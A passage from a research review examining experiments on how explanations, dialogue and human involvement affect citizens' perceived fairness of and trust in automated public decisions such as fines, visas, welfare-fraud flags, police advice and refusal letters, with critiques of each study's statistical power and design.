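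None of these studies observed drivers who had received a fine. A council could count how many open the camera images online, but many would be looking for grounds to appeal. Drawing on Chan's second experiment, the council could offer the images again after a driver has paid and can no longer object. Drivers who open them at that point would have little to gain except information.

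## Fines decided by an AI at a public service kiosk

Some fines require judgement, unlike camera-issued parking fines, where a council has little left to decide once it knows where a car stood and whether it had a permit. Since 2023, Saja Aljuneidi of OFFIS, a German institute for information technology, and her colleagues have studied how citizens react when an AI makes such judgements. They mainly asked whether people found the decision fair, and in some studies also whether they were satisfied with it or willing to see such a system adopted. The most direct evidence on trust comes from a student's thesis about parking fines in Rotterdam. In all of this work people judged an official decision, whereas the readers of GPT-4's explanations learned only why fines took so long to process.

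### A kiosk that can waive a fine

In *Did That AI Just Charge Me a Fine?*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2023) had citizens use a self-service kiosk that either imposed or waived a fine. Only some of the citizens had a dialogue with the kiosk as part of the decision. All of them then rated how fair the decision was and how satisfied they were.

The kiosk came out of a research project in the German state of Lower Saxony. The University of Oldenburg's project page, *Smart Self-Service Systems in the Municipal Administration of Lower Saxony (ISSS.Kom)*, describes a machine for passport offices that would understand speech, facial expressions and gestures and answer aloud. According to the page, the technology of the time could not fully do this, so Aljuneidi and colleagues ran a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person operates a machine that seems to act on its own. A current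 language model could probably hold the conversation, so a repeat of the study might not need the hidden person.

The kiosk had discretion, meaning the law let it choose between several lawful outcomes. Suppose two people come in with identity cards that expired in March. One forgot to renew, and the other was in hospital. German law lets an authority decide whether to pursue a minor offence, so a clerk could fine the first person and let the second off. (Officials who decide on visas or welfare often have much more discretion than this.) The hospital stay is not in the file, so a kiosk has to ask about it, and a dialogue can then provide facts for the decision as well as courtesy.

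Citizens did not generally object to a fully autonomous system with the power to decide fines, and their perceptions improved when the kiosk involved them through a dialogue. The study's abstract does not give the size of this improvement. People's views also depended on how the kiosk justified its decision and whether they gained from it. The latter is an example of outcome favourability, meaning whether a decision goes for or against the person judging it. This is one reason to distinguish satisfaction from fairness, since someone who escapes a fine may be very satisfied with a decision that looks arbitrary.

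In a real office, a dialogue could make a fine seem fairer because people may value being heard, whatever the outcome, and because they may get a better result, as the hospital patient would. A hidden operator allows researchers to fix the outcome beforehand, so that the dialogue can't lead to a better result. If Aljuneidi and colleagues did this, people found the kiosk fairer even though nothing they told it could change the decision. That would be good news for an office that wants contented visitors but more worrying for the visitors, since the office could get the same benefit while ignoring what they say.

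A dialogue also takes longer than a bare decision, and people probably learn more from it about what the kiosk takes into account. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement. German authorities already have to let people comment before fining them, usually on a form, so the practical question is whether a conversation has an effect that the form doesn't.

### More detail about the reasons for a fine

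The next study, *Why the Fine, AI?* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2024), focused on the justification of the fine and compared explanations with different levels of detail. According to Lahaye's university lecture *Explainable AI* (2024), people rated informational and distributive fairness higher when explanations contained more detail. Distributive fairness is the perceived fairness of the outcome itself, here the decision about the fine. Lahaye calls the result a correlation, while the paper's title refers to an effect, which is the right word if participants were randomly assigned to the explanations.

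An explanation of a discretionary fine can include the office's reason for not waiving it, which a camera fine's explanation does not need. A hypothetical notice might say, "Your identity card expired on 3 March, and the law requires you to hold a valid one." This gives the fact and the rule, but not why the office imposed a fine it could have waived. A fuller notice might add, "We did not waive the fine because we had sent you two reminders." German law does not require that last sentence, so an office that wants its fines to seem fair may have to write more than the law requires.

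The gain in informational fairness matches the loan experiments, where people consistently felt better informed after reading an explanation. The gain in distributive fairness is more interesting, because an explanation doesn't change the size of the fine. Langer and Valera's participants also found loan refusals fairer when the bank gave a short reason, so in both domains reasons seem to make an unwelcome decision look more deserved.

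Higher fairness ratings for a detailed notice are desirable only when the fine is deserved. A driver or card holder who reads that the office sent two reminders can see why it was strict, but someone who never received them should find the fine less fair after reading the notice. To test whether people react this way, researchers would need to include explanations that reveal a mistake. The FCA's credit experiment did this, and its participants often accepted refusals that followed from a badly designed rule. The higher ratings for a detailed notice could come from the same kind of acceptance.

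Lahaye quotes two comments from the study which show that more detailed explanations may not change some people's views. One participant called the fine a good example of where AI is unsuitable and hoped nobody would ever introduce such systems. Better reasons are unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to an AI making the decision. The other thought the AI fairer than an official because it could not decide out of sympathy, but regretted losing the human who "might have turned a blind eye". This person seems to have assumed that an AI always applies the rule strictly. An AI with discretion can be lenient, but an authority that uses one may have to tell people so before they believe it.

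### An expired identity card and a spare room

A small fine is a limited test of whether people accept an AI with discretion, so Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, added a decision with more at stake. They had 43 people use a kiosk for two tasks, renewing an identity card and applying for social housing. A hidden person again operated the kiosk. Each participant experienced one of three arrangements: the AI decided alone, the AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with the AI's advice.

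*Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes the study's procedure in more detail. Participants acted for a fictional man called Max Mustermann, the German equivalent of John Doe. His identity card had expired, so he could face a small fine. In the housing task, he met the standard criteria but wanted an extra room for his son's visits, and granting it was discretionary. After each task, participants rated procedural, informational and distributive fairness and said whether they would want such a system adopted. The researchers then interviewed them.

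Aljuneidi and colleagues found no significant effects in the ratings. With 43 participants, the study would have missed quite large differences, so it cannot show that people judge an AI the same way whether a small fine or a home is at stake.

The comparison of the card with the housing is the study's strongest because all 43 participants did both tasks. The following estimates assume that people answer on a seven-point scale, that their scores typically lie 1.5 points from the average, and that their ratings on the two tasks are moderately correlated (0.5). Even this comparison would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 0.7 points. If the two averages had been equal, the margin of error would still have been nearly half a point in either direction.

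The comparison between the arrangements is much weaker because each had only about 14 people. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 points or more. If people really saw human decisions as fairer by 0.75 points, a moderate effect, a study of this size would have missed it about three times in four. The same 1.6-point limit applies to perhaps the most interesting possibility, that people want a human more when the stakes are higher, because testing this interaction means comparing the gap between the two tasks across groups of 14.

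According to OwnYourAI, participants often misjudged who had made the decision and assumed that the AI was in control even when a civil servant had the final say. If they could not tell the arrangements apart, we would expect similar ratings, and we can learn little from the ratings about real human involvement. The two tasks also differed in more than their stakes. One involved a possible penalty and the other a request, and a father who wants a room for his son invites more sympathy than someone with an expired card, so even a significant difference would have been hard to attribute to the stakes.

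Larger studies have produced conflicting results on whether human involvement matters. *Algorithmic decision-making in public e-services and its influence on citizens' legitimacy perceptions* reports no systematic difference between people served by an algorithm and people served by an official, in a sample of 1,214 Germans. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, people rated decisions as fairest when a machine made predictions and humans were heavily involved, and as least fair when the machine decided alone. The pattern was similar across the contexts tested, including predictive policing. The null result from 43 people is compatible with either study's findings.

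In the interviews, participants did distinguish between the tasks. OwnYourAI reports that they readily accepted the AI deciding alone on the identity card because it was quick, and some thought a human check there was unnecessary or even counterproductive. For the housing application, they wanted a person who could understand Max's situation. Approval of the AI's decision by a civil servant out of sight seemed symbolic to them, and they suggested showing the official's name and picture or offering a video call.

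Participants also found the kiosk's questions rigid, and wanted to clarify, negotiate and hear what would have led to another result. Aljuneidi and colleagues conclude that citizens want a dialogue before the decision so they can describe their circumstances, and another afterwards to make an appeal easier.

These interviews are better evidence than the ratings of what people care about, but they don't show how much people care. Participants could ask for a human, a conversation and an appeal without giving anything up, whereas a resident who had to wait six weeks for the human might choose the AI. The interviews also took place after both tasks, so participants could compare two decisions, while someone at a real counter has only one.

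### Interactive explanations in a child-welfare case

If people want to talk to the system, an explanation they can question should seem fairer than a fixed text. *From Explaining to Engaging* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an online survey of 562 people. Participants read about an AI that made a child-welfare decision for which the law allowed several plausible outcomes. One version of the explanation was a fixed text, another let participants reorder the factors behind the decision, and a third let them ask questions and get answers.

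The versions did not differ significantly in perceived fairness or in people's willingness to adopt the system. The explanation's content and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more. The null result for the versions is more informative than the one from the kiosk. With about 187 people per version, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.4 points, on the same assumptions as before. Interactivity could still have a small effect on perceived fairness in this setting, but probably not a large one.

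The survey by Aljuneidi and colleagues, with 562 respondents, is also much larger than Sunny's loan game, in which 15 players gave the interactive explanation the highest trust scores. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because only Sunny measured trust. But a bank or council planning to pay for an interactive explanation should give more weight to the survey.

The 2023 dialogue improved people's perceptions, but the 2025 question-and-answer session didn't. One likely reason is that the kiosk's dialogue was part of making the decision, so citizens could reasonably think their answers counted. In the question-and-answer session, people could only learn more about a decision the AI had already made. If this is right, people valued having a say, and dialogue alone did little to improve their perceptions.

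The loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, which found a benefit from a right of appeal, fits this account fairly well. The common feature of an appeal and a dialogue before a penalty may be the chance to change the result.

Other differences could also explain why the results diverge. People stood in front of the kiosk but read about the child-welfare case in an online survey, where asking a question may feel like extra work. People may also be willing to discuss a small fine with a machine but not a child's future, however responsive the machine is.

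A single experiment could separate these explanations. Everyone would receive the same fine from the same kiosk, but some people would talk with it before the decision and others afterward. Within each group, the researchers would tell half the participants that their answers could change the outcome. If being heard matters most, ratings should rise mainly among people who talk with the kiosk beforehand and believe their answers could affect the decision. The timing should make little difference if people simply like conversation.

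### Four letters about a parking fine in Rotterdam

None of these experiments had trust as its main outcome. Zijlstra (2023) did measure trust in *Why did I receive a parking fine?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. The thesis also distinguished access to the algorithm and its data from an explanation of how the authority reached the decision, both of which authorities often call transparency.

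Zijlstra asked 119 people to imagine that the municipality of Rotterdam had fined them €69.26 for not paying to park. Each person received one of four letters at random. One letter contained an explanation of the fine, one contained an offer of access to information, one contained both, and one contained neither. The explanation described how a car with a camera had photographed the number plate, how the system had checked it against the parking and permit records, and how an officer had looked at the photos and confirmed the offence. The offer said that people could request information about the algorithm, its training data and their own data.

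Participants rated their trust in the municipality from 1 to 5 before and after reading the letter, using twelve statements about its competence, goodwill and honesty. Strictly, these statements measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust itself. Participants also rated procedural fairness.

| Letter | People | Trust before | Trust after | Procedural fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 3.52 | 3.53 | 3.79 |
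| Access only | 27 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 3.65 |
| Explanation only | 33 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 4.09 |
| Both | 29 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 4.34 |

After reading the letters, the four groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.205), but they did in procedural fairness (p = 0.013). Compared with the two letters without an explanation, the two with one raised procedural fairness by an average of about 0.5 points (margin of error about 0.3). Trust rose by only 0.1 points more with an explanation than without (margin of error roughly 0.15). Access made almost no difference to either.

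Zijlstra nevertheless concludes that access and explanation each increase trust. The regressions behind this conclusion adjust for people's past experience with the municipal administration but not for their trust before they read the letter, which is the best available predictor. The group that got neither an explanation nor access was the least trusting from the start. It began 0.23 points below the group that got both and ended 0.32 points below, so most of the final gap existed before people read the letter.

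The result for access on overall trust is also a problem because it became significant only after Zijlstra adjusted for procedural fairness, which participants had rated after reading the letter. The access-only letter had the lowest fairness rating of the four, so the adjusted result in effect estimates how much people would have trusted the municipality if the letter had seemed fairer than it did.

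The thesis also reports that the letter with both features had no effect on trust, and suggests that it contained too much information, but the estimates don't support this. Adjusting only for past experience, trust was higher than in the group with neither feature by 0.23 points for access, 0.28 for the explanation and 0.24 for both. These differences are nearly equal, although only the one for the explanation is statistically significant, and only narrowly. The letter with both features was the longest and also got the highest fairness rating, which is hard to reconcile with information overload.

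The study design may have hidden part of the explanation's effect. Before the letter, participants read an introduction that described the camera car, the two databases and the officer's check. The explanation in the letter largely repeated this introduction and applied it to their own car, so people with the bare letter knew almost as much about the procedure as everyone else. Real drivers get no such introduction, so an explanation might affect them more. The offer of access was also weak, because participants saw no data or code, only a sentence saying that they could ask to see them.

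Zijlstra recruited participants through WhatsApp, LinkedIn and Facebook, and 69% were between 21 and 30. More than half had no car, and 70% had received no parking fine in the past two years. The study is a student thesis with about 30 people per letter, so it deserves less weight than the larger loan experiments. Its conclusions about trust go further than its data support. Its figures on fairness are more convincing, and they agree with what Aljuneidi and colleagues found for detailed explanations. In Zijlstra's scenario an officer confirmed the fine, so the thesis does not cover fines that a machine issues alone.

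No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the explanation given for a parking or traffic fine. In the closest newer work on enforcement, Yurrita et al. (2025) interviewed 21 people about algorithms that enforce policies, then tested how 223 others responded to differences in the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile affected how capable and well-meaning people thought the decision-maker was.

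## Visa refusals, welfare-fraud suspicion and police advice

Zijlstra took the distinction between access and explanation from earlier work by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University, who has helped to run several of the public-sector experiments that measured trust as a main outcome. Citizens in these experiments trusted an automated decision or recommendation more when it came with an explanation. The researchers detected no such increase among police officers.

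### A refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested access and explanation in two scenarios: a visa refusal, where the authority had little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the authority had a lot.

Two invented notices show how the scenarios differ. A visa office might write, "You need €50 for each day of your stay, so €1,000 for twenty days, and your bank statement shows €600." Anyone can check that sum, but few applicants could make much use of the program's code. A welfare office might write, "Our system selected your claim because your household uses far less water than others of its size." This explains the suspicion but doesn't show whether the claimant committed fraud. The claimant may have moved out or spent two months in hospital, and an official has to decide whether to investigate.

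Explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access did. Part of this effect carried over from trust in the algorithm to trust in the human decision-maker. People may reasonably think better of an official who can give grounds for a decision. But the official may only have passed on the computer's result, and would then gain trust from an explanation of work they did not do.

Grimmelikhuijsen's questionnaire mostly measures perceived trustworthiness. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) later used the scale with police officers and printed four of its statements. The statements cover whether people trust that the AI used the correct information, gave a correct recommendation, assessed the situation honestly and used all relevant information. An explanation that lists the information bears directly on the first and last statements, so some of the gain in trust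 almost follows from the wording of the questions. The trust scale that Schoeffer and colleagues used for home loans has the same weakness.

Third, the effects were not robust across the two scenarios. Discretion is the most obvious explanation, but the scenarios also differ in other ways. The visa refusal ends a procedure that the applicant started by asking for a decision. The suspicion of welfare fraud starts a procedure that the person did not ask for, and it accuses them of dishonesty, which a visa refusal need not do.

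Dutch readers had a further reason to react differently to the welfare case. Zijlstra recounts how the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated many parents, most of them with dual nationality, as fraudsters and stopped their childcare benefits. Algorithms had flagged thousands of families. People who remember this may distrust any automated suspicion of benefit fraud, however well the authority explains it.

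To isolate the effect of discretion, researchers would have to keep the decision the same and change only the law. All participants could read about the same stopped benefit, but half would be told that the law required the office to stop it, and half that an official could have let it continue. If the explanation raised trust by different amounts in the two groups, discretion would be the likely cause.

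### The same experiment in China

*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access mattered too, and the effects were larger where the authority had more discretion. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

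The two studies may disagree less about access than that label suggests. Grimmelikhuijsen found that access had a weaker effect than explanation and was not enough on its own, which is compatible with a small effect. Suppose access has the same small effect in both countries, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it. Only one of the two would then detect it 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If each study had only a 50% chance, this would happen half the time. The abstracts report the direction of the effects but not their size, so they don't show whether access really worked better in China.

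If the difference is real, national culture is only one possible reason for it. The following also differed, or may have:

- **The date.** Grimmelikhuijsen finished the original article by 2022, and the replication appeared in August 2025. ChatGPT came out in between, so the later participants had probably used an AI system themselves.
- **The language.** Words such as "trust" and "honest" may be easier or harder to agree with in Chinese than in Dutch.
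- **The law and its reputation.** Participants know roughly how much freedom their own officials have, so the same scenario can suggest more discretion in one country than in the other. The Dutch participants also had the childcare benefits scandal in mind, or could have.
- **What people expect from access.** The Dutch government runs a public register of algorithms, which listed 117 of them in 2023, according to Zijlstra. An offer of access may impress people more where they are not used to one.
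- **The participants.** Two samples can differ in age, education and confidence in government before anyone reads a scenario. People who already give an authority six points out of seven have little room to give it more.

Even an exact repeat of the experiment in two countries could not separate the effect of culture from that of other differences between them. Researchers would need to run it in several countries at about the same time, measure confidence in government beforehand, and test whether the effect of access differs between countries by more than chance would explain.

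The larger effects under high discretion are easier to understand, because an authority that could have decided otherwise has more to explain, as with the fines that a kiosk could waive. But the replication used Grimmelikhuijsen's design. If it kept the same two scenarios, the high-discretion case was again an accusation and the low-discretion case was again a refused request.

Access could still be useful even if it had little effect on citizens' trust. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who worked with Grimmelikhuijsen, argues in a doctoral thesis that authorities often improve a system once they have to show others how it works. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of the thesis, adds that citizens, regulators and journalists need different information. A regulator with access to all the cases can see that a fraud-detection system singles out people with dual nationality,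 which a claimant can't tell from one letter.

### Police advice not to report a fraud

Nieuwenhuizen's own experiments with citizens measured what people did as well as what they thought. They used a mock version of a tool the Dutch police built to advise people with complaints about online purchases whether to file an official report. Bex (2024) writes in *AI, Law and beyond* that the real tool receives about 60,000 complaints a year and that many are not about fraud. For example, a buyer may have received the wrong product. The tool's advice saves the police from checking every complaint by hand.

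The tool applies rules taken from the Dutch criminal code and police policy. In Bex's simplified version, a case is presumably fraud if the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product and the seller used deception, such as a false address. A failed delivery is an exception. The software identifies the facts in the buyer's account and limits its questions to missing facts that could still change the conclusion.

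In one example, someone pays for a bicycle from a seller who claims to live far away. The bicycle never arrives, and the buyer discovers on Facebook that the seller lives nearby. The software now has a record of the payment, the missing bicycle and the false address. One deception is enough, so the software does not need to check for a false website, and its next question is whether the buyer has waited long enough. *The National Police Lab AI* (Bex, 2023), a set of slides, shows the reply to a buyer who has not: the case does not count as fraud because the buyer did not wait at least five days, and the police recommend not filing a report at this point.

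The buyer can still file a report if the tool recommends against it. This makes the tool useful for research, because a buyer who files anyway has not relied on the recommendation.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with representative samples. In the first, 717 people used a mock tool to report a fraud. According to an earlier abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, everyone received the same recommendation and then decided whether to file a report. The researchers randomly varied the explanation. A procedural explanation described how the tool worked, a rationale gave the reason for the specific recommendation, and a combined explanation did both.

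Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues found increases in trusting beliefs, trusting intentions and trust-related behaviour, which correspond closely to perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance. Most of the other experiments measured only one of these three.

According to Bex's slides, 40% to 60% of people without an explanation still filed a report across the two experiments, compared with 20% to 35% of those who read one. If the first experiment had four equal groups of about 179 people each, a fall from 50% to 30% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

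An earlier figure suggests a larger effect but is less reliable. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, a news item from early 2021, states that 72% of people whom the live tool advised not to report a crime reported it anyway, and that specific reasons could cut this to 9.4%, "as shown in the experiment". But the 72% are people who believed that a seller had cheated them and perhaps hoped to get their money back, while the 9.4% are survey participants. The 9.4% is also well below the 20% to 35% in Bex's slides, perhaps because it comes from a single version of the explanation or from an early count.

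After the first experiment, Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the live tool's messages so that each gave the specific reason for the advice. The police could have compared filing rates before and after the change. That comparison would be better evidence about real victims than either survey, although other things might have changed at the same time.

The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested "directive explanations", which tell people how to get the outcome they want. The impatient buyer, for example, could be told to wait until five days have passed and then report the seller. According to the earlier abstract, these explanations had a limited but real effect on trust. Langer and Valera's loan applicants also rated advice somewhat higher than a bare reason, so telling people what to do next seems to help a little in both settings.

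A buyer who learns about the five-day rule may skip the report because filing it today seems pointless, whatever they think of the police or the tool. Trusting beliefs also increased, which suggests that trust explains some of the drop in reports, but the drop probably overstates the gain in trust.

The experiments also can't show whether explanations help people recognise bad advice, because everyone received the same recommendation. Buyers know when they paid, so they would notice if the tool had the wrong date. But they can't check another reason given in the rewritten messages, that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy. If that list is out of date, a persuasive explanation could stop a victim from reporting a real fraud.

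### Whether effort matters more than content

The different explanations had similar results. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest that people may trust a recommendation more because they see the government make an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains.

The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the content of the explanation could matter a fair amount without producing a significant result. With about 179 people per group, if 27% of each group filed a report, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points. The study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 13 points or more.

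In Utrecht University's news item, Nieuwenhuizen says that the specific reason had a substantive positive effect on trust and the procedural explanation only a small one. This is hard to reconcile with the later conclusion that the type of explanation made little difference, since both concern the first experiment. The researchers may have analysed the data differently for the published article. The article should carry more weight, but the police rewrote their messages based on the earlier finding.

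The combined explanation is also a problem for the idea that people reward effort. It visibly took more effort than either of its parts, so it should have raised trust the most, yet the explanations varied too little for it to have been far ahead. Perhaps people only care whether the authority has made some effort, not how much. But they may equally want one good reason and have little use for a second.

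Other research supports the broader idea that an explanation can have an effect even if people don't use what it contains. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed they could get an explanation, even if they never read it. This false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The researchers attribute the effect to a feeling of empowerment, not to gratitude for someone's effort. Zijlstra's offer of access to the parking algorithm should have had a similar effect, but trust in the municipality hardly changed in groups of about 30 people.

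Every police explanation contained some information, so the experiments did not separate the effect of effort from the effect of content. A better test would add an explanation of the same length that contains no information, such as a paragraph saying that the police have carefully assessed the complaint under the applicable rules. It could also include a specific reason that is plainly wrong, for example that the buyer waited only two days when the scenario says three weeks. If trust depends on effort, both should raise it about as much as the true reason does. If trust depends on content, the explanation without information should have little effect and the wrong reason should lower trust.

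Researchers could also vary the effort directly by showing everyone the same sentence, but telling half of them that an officer wrote it for their case and the other half that the software produced it automatically. The reason itself could then not account for any difference in trust.

### Police officers who receive advice

Selten and colleagues gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock AI system that predicted how suspects would flee. The officers read about a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing, and chose where to help close off the area. About 400 officers received the survey in May 2021. The researchers used answers from 124 of them, who completed 294 scenarios in total.

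The study randomly varied whether the recommended location matched or contradicted what officers would normally think, and whether the recommendation came with a reason. Officers had told the researchers that suspects in robberies like the one described nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so a location near the motorway matched their judgement. The reason given for that location was that robbers often flee that way. For the other location, the reason was that closing it would stop the suspects from reaching the next town.

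The officers then rated how trustworthy the recommendation was, from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation contradicted the officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 | +0.25 |
| Recommendation matched it | 5.26 | 5.25 | −0.01 |

Officers rated recommendations significantly higher when they matched their own judgement, by about 0.38 points after the researchers adjusted for repeated answers from the same person. Explanations added 0.13 points, which was not significant. The 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible. Selten and colleagues say a larger study might find a small effect, but doubt it would matter much in practice.

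The averages suggest that an explanation might help when the officer disagrees with the AI and have no effect when the officer already agrees. That would make sense, because officers who already agree don't need convincing. But the difference between the two effects is 0.26 points, with a margin of error of about 0.63, so the pattern could be noise.

The scale came from Grimmelikhuijsen's work with citizens, so the questions alone probably do not account for the contrast between officers and citizens. The contrast may come mainly from the explanations. A buyer who reads about the five-day rule learns something new about how the police work, whereas an officer already knows that robbers flee by motorway and can also judge the advice from experience. The officers did notice the extra sentence, since they found the explained recommendations somewhat more detailed.

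Like the people who acted as loan officers for Sunny and Chan, the police officers used the system and were not the subjects of its decisions.

Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following it, though the uncertainty ranges from almost nothing to about 60%. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe the aim as appropriate reliance, meaning neither stubbornly rejecting an AI's advice nor complacently accepting it. Officers who favour advice that confirms their own view will catch some of the AI's mistakes, but only those that look wrong to them. If the AI's advice reflects an officer's own prejudice about a neighbourhood, both the advice and the prejudice go uncorrected.

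### Child protection in Finland

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) used survey experiments on automated decisions in child protection to compare 3,245 Finnish citizens with 842 top-level public administrators. The researchers varied how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion a human kept over the decision. Transparency and human discretion both made the decision seem more legitimate, and both had larger effects on the administrators.

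Legitimacy is close to trust, but it concerns whether people accept that an authority may decide in this way. A parent might accept that a child protection office has the right to use an algorithm and still not want to depend on it. Transparency about an algorithm is also broader than an explanation of one family's case, so the study supports the other findings only indirectly.

The study's size is a strength, but it also means that even a very small effect could be statistically significant. If the researchers divided each sample in half, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations among citizens and about 0.2 among administrators. On the seven-point scale in the earlier examples, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, 0.1 standard deviations is 0.15 points. No authority would notice a change that small in its daily work. The gap between the two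 groups must have been somewhat larger, at least about 0.15 standard deviations, for the researchers to distinguish it from chance.

The administrators reacted strongly, so professionals are probably not just harder to impress than citizens. The police officers were deciding whether to accept advice on a task they knew well, whereas the administrators were judging whether a way of making decisions was legitimate. Someone who has to defend a decision to a court or a minister may value transparency for reasons that a citizen does not share. If so, officials who judge a planned system's transparency by their own reaction may overestimate how much it will reassure the public.

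"Discretion" also refers to how much of the decision a human kept in the Finnish study, whereas in Grimmelikhuijsen's scenarios it referred to how much choice the law left the authority. An authority can have wide discretion in the legal sense and hand all of it to an algorithm, as when the kiosk decided alone whether to waive a fine. The Finnish result therefore suggests that people prefer a human to make such choices, but it does not show that explanations work better when the law leaves more choice.

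That preference may partly reflect beliefs about accuracy. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, which covers policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, found that perceived accuracy partly explained why people considered some arrangements fairer than others. An authority could publish how often its algorithm and its officials make mistakes. If the algorithm makes fewer, people might want less human involvement, but the fairness ratings also depended on things other than accuracy, so the figures alone may not persuade them.

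## Experiments that tested explanations in several domains

An experiment on loans and one on visas usually differ in participants, questions and wording as well as domain. Testing comparable explanations in several domains within one study avoids some of these differences, but few researchers have done this. Grimmelikhuijsen compared a visa refusal with a suspicion of welfare fraud. In the study that included both fines and loans, the explanations covered only delays. In the largest experiment of this kind, a reason specific to the applicant made refusals seem fairer in all three domains tested, but by very different amounts.

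### Four styles of explanation for loans, insurance and work

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in the UK to judge hypothetical automated decisions about a personal loan, a promotion, the price of car insurance, an overbooked flight and a frozen bank account. Every decision went against the person affected. All the decision-makers were employers or private companies, so the study covers lending but not decisions by public authorities.

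The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

- **Input influence** was a feature-importance explanation.
- **Sensitivity** was a counterfactual explanation that covered each fact in turn.
- **Case-based** explanations described a similar person from the past. Sarah, who missed the cheapest insurance price, learned that Claire, a customer with much the same driving habits, had later had an accident.
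- **Demographic** explanations gave statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

Nineteen people first talked through 15 cases in a laboratory. Some objected to any judgement based on other people's behaviour, and one pointed out that nobody can act on the percentage of women whose accounts a bank has frozen. One participant found sensitivity explanations fairer because they told the borrower what to change.

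In an online experiment, 325 people then read 12 cases each. Four groups of 65 each saw a different style of explanation throughout, and a fifth group saw no explanations. The researchers had dropped the flight because nearly everyone in the laboratory found it unfair. Style made little difference to whether people thought the process was fair, the facts appropriate or the outcome deserved, except for the fairness of the process for loans (p = 0.046) and the appropriateness of the facts (p = 0.001). With several questions about four settings, chance alone would often produce one result like the 0.046, but the other is harder to attribute to chance. With groups of 65, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so smaller effects of style are quite possible. The published tests compare only the four styles with each other, so they do not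 show whether any explanation was better than none.

Style mattered more in a further experiment, in which 65 people read about someone turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. The style affected how participants rated the fairness of the process and the appropriateness of the facts, for both loans and insurance. Case-based explanations did worst, and the difference was most consistent when they were compared with sensitivity-based explanations. For loans but not for insurance, style also significantly affected whether people thought the outcome was deserved. Binns and colleagues did not test whether loans and insurance differed, so this result is not evidence that the domain had an effect.

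People seem to notice the style of an explanation mainly when they can compare it with another explanation. A borrower who applies to several banks may be able to do that, but a driver normally gets only one letter about a fine.

### Reasons for refusing a refugee, a parent and a student

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether a reason helps at all, and with far more people. They recruited 4,250 participants to match the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Everyone read three refusals in random order:

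- An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne asked to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived.
- A mother asked for a place at one of three bilingual daycare centres near her home.
- A business psychology graduate applied for a master's degree in psychology.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of letter, and the participant saw that kind in all three cases. In the daycare case, the shortest letter only refused the place. Another added an empty reason, that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations. A third gave the general rule, that allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres. The remaining two gave the rule and an individual reason, which was either the cause (the chosen centres had no place available) or a counterfactual (the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away).

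Half of the letters carried an official's signature, and the rest stated that the decision was completely automatic. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, both on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

| Letter | Signed by an official | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
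| Empty reason | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| Rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.22 |
| Rule and cause | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the automated figures for the last two letters. The order here agrees with the paper's text and regressions.)

Individual reasons raised fairness ratings by 1.1 to 1.2 points for automated decisions and by about 0.8 for human ones. The difference in gains is statistically significant and reduced the gap between human and automated decisions by more than half. Reasons may matter more in an automated letter because it lacks a signature suggesting that someone considered the case. German administrative law exempts some automated decisions from the duty to give reasons, as Henning and Langenbach note, so an authority may be allowed to omit reasons where they would help most.

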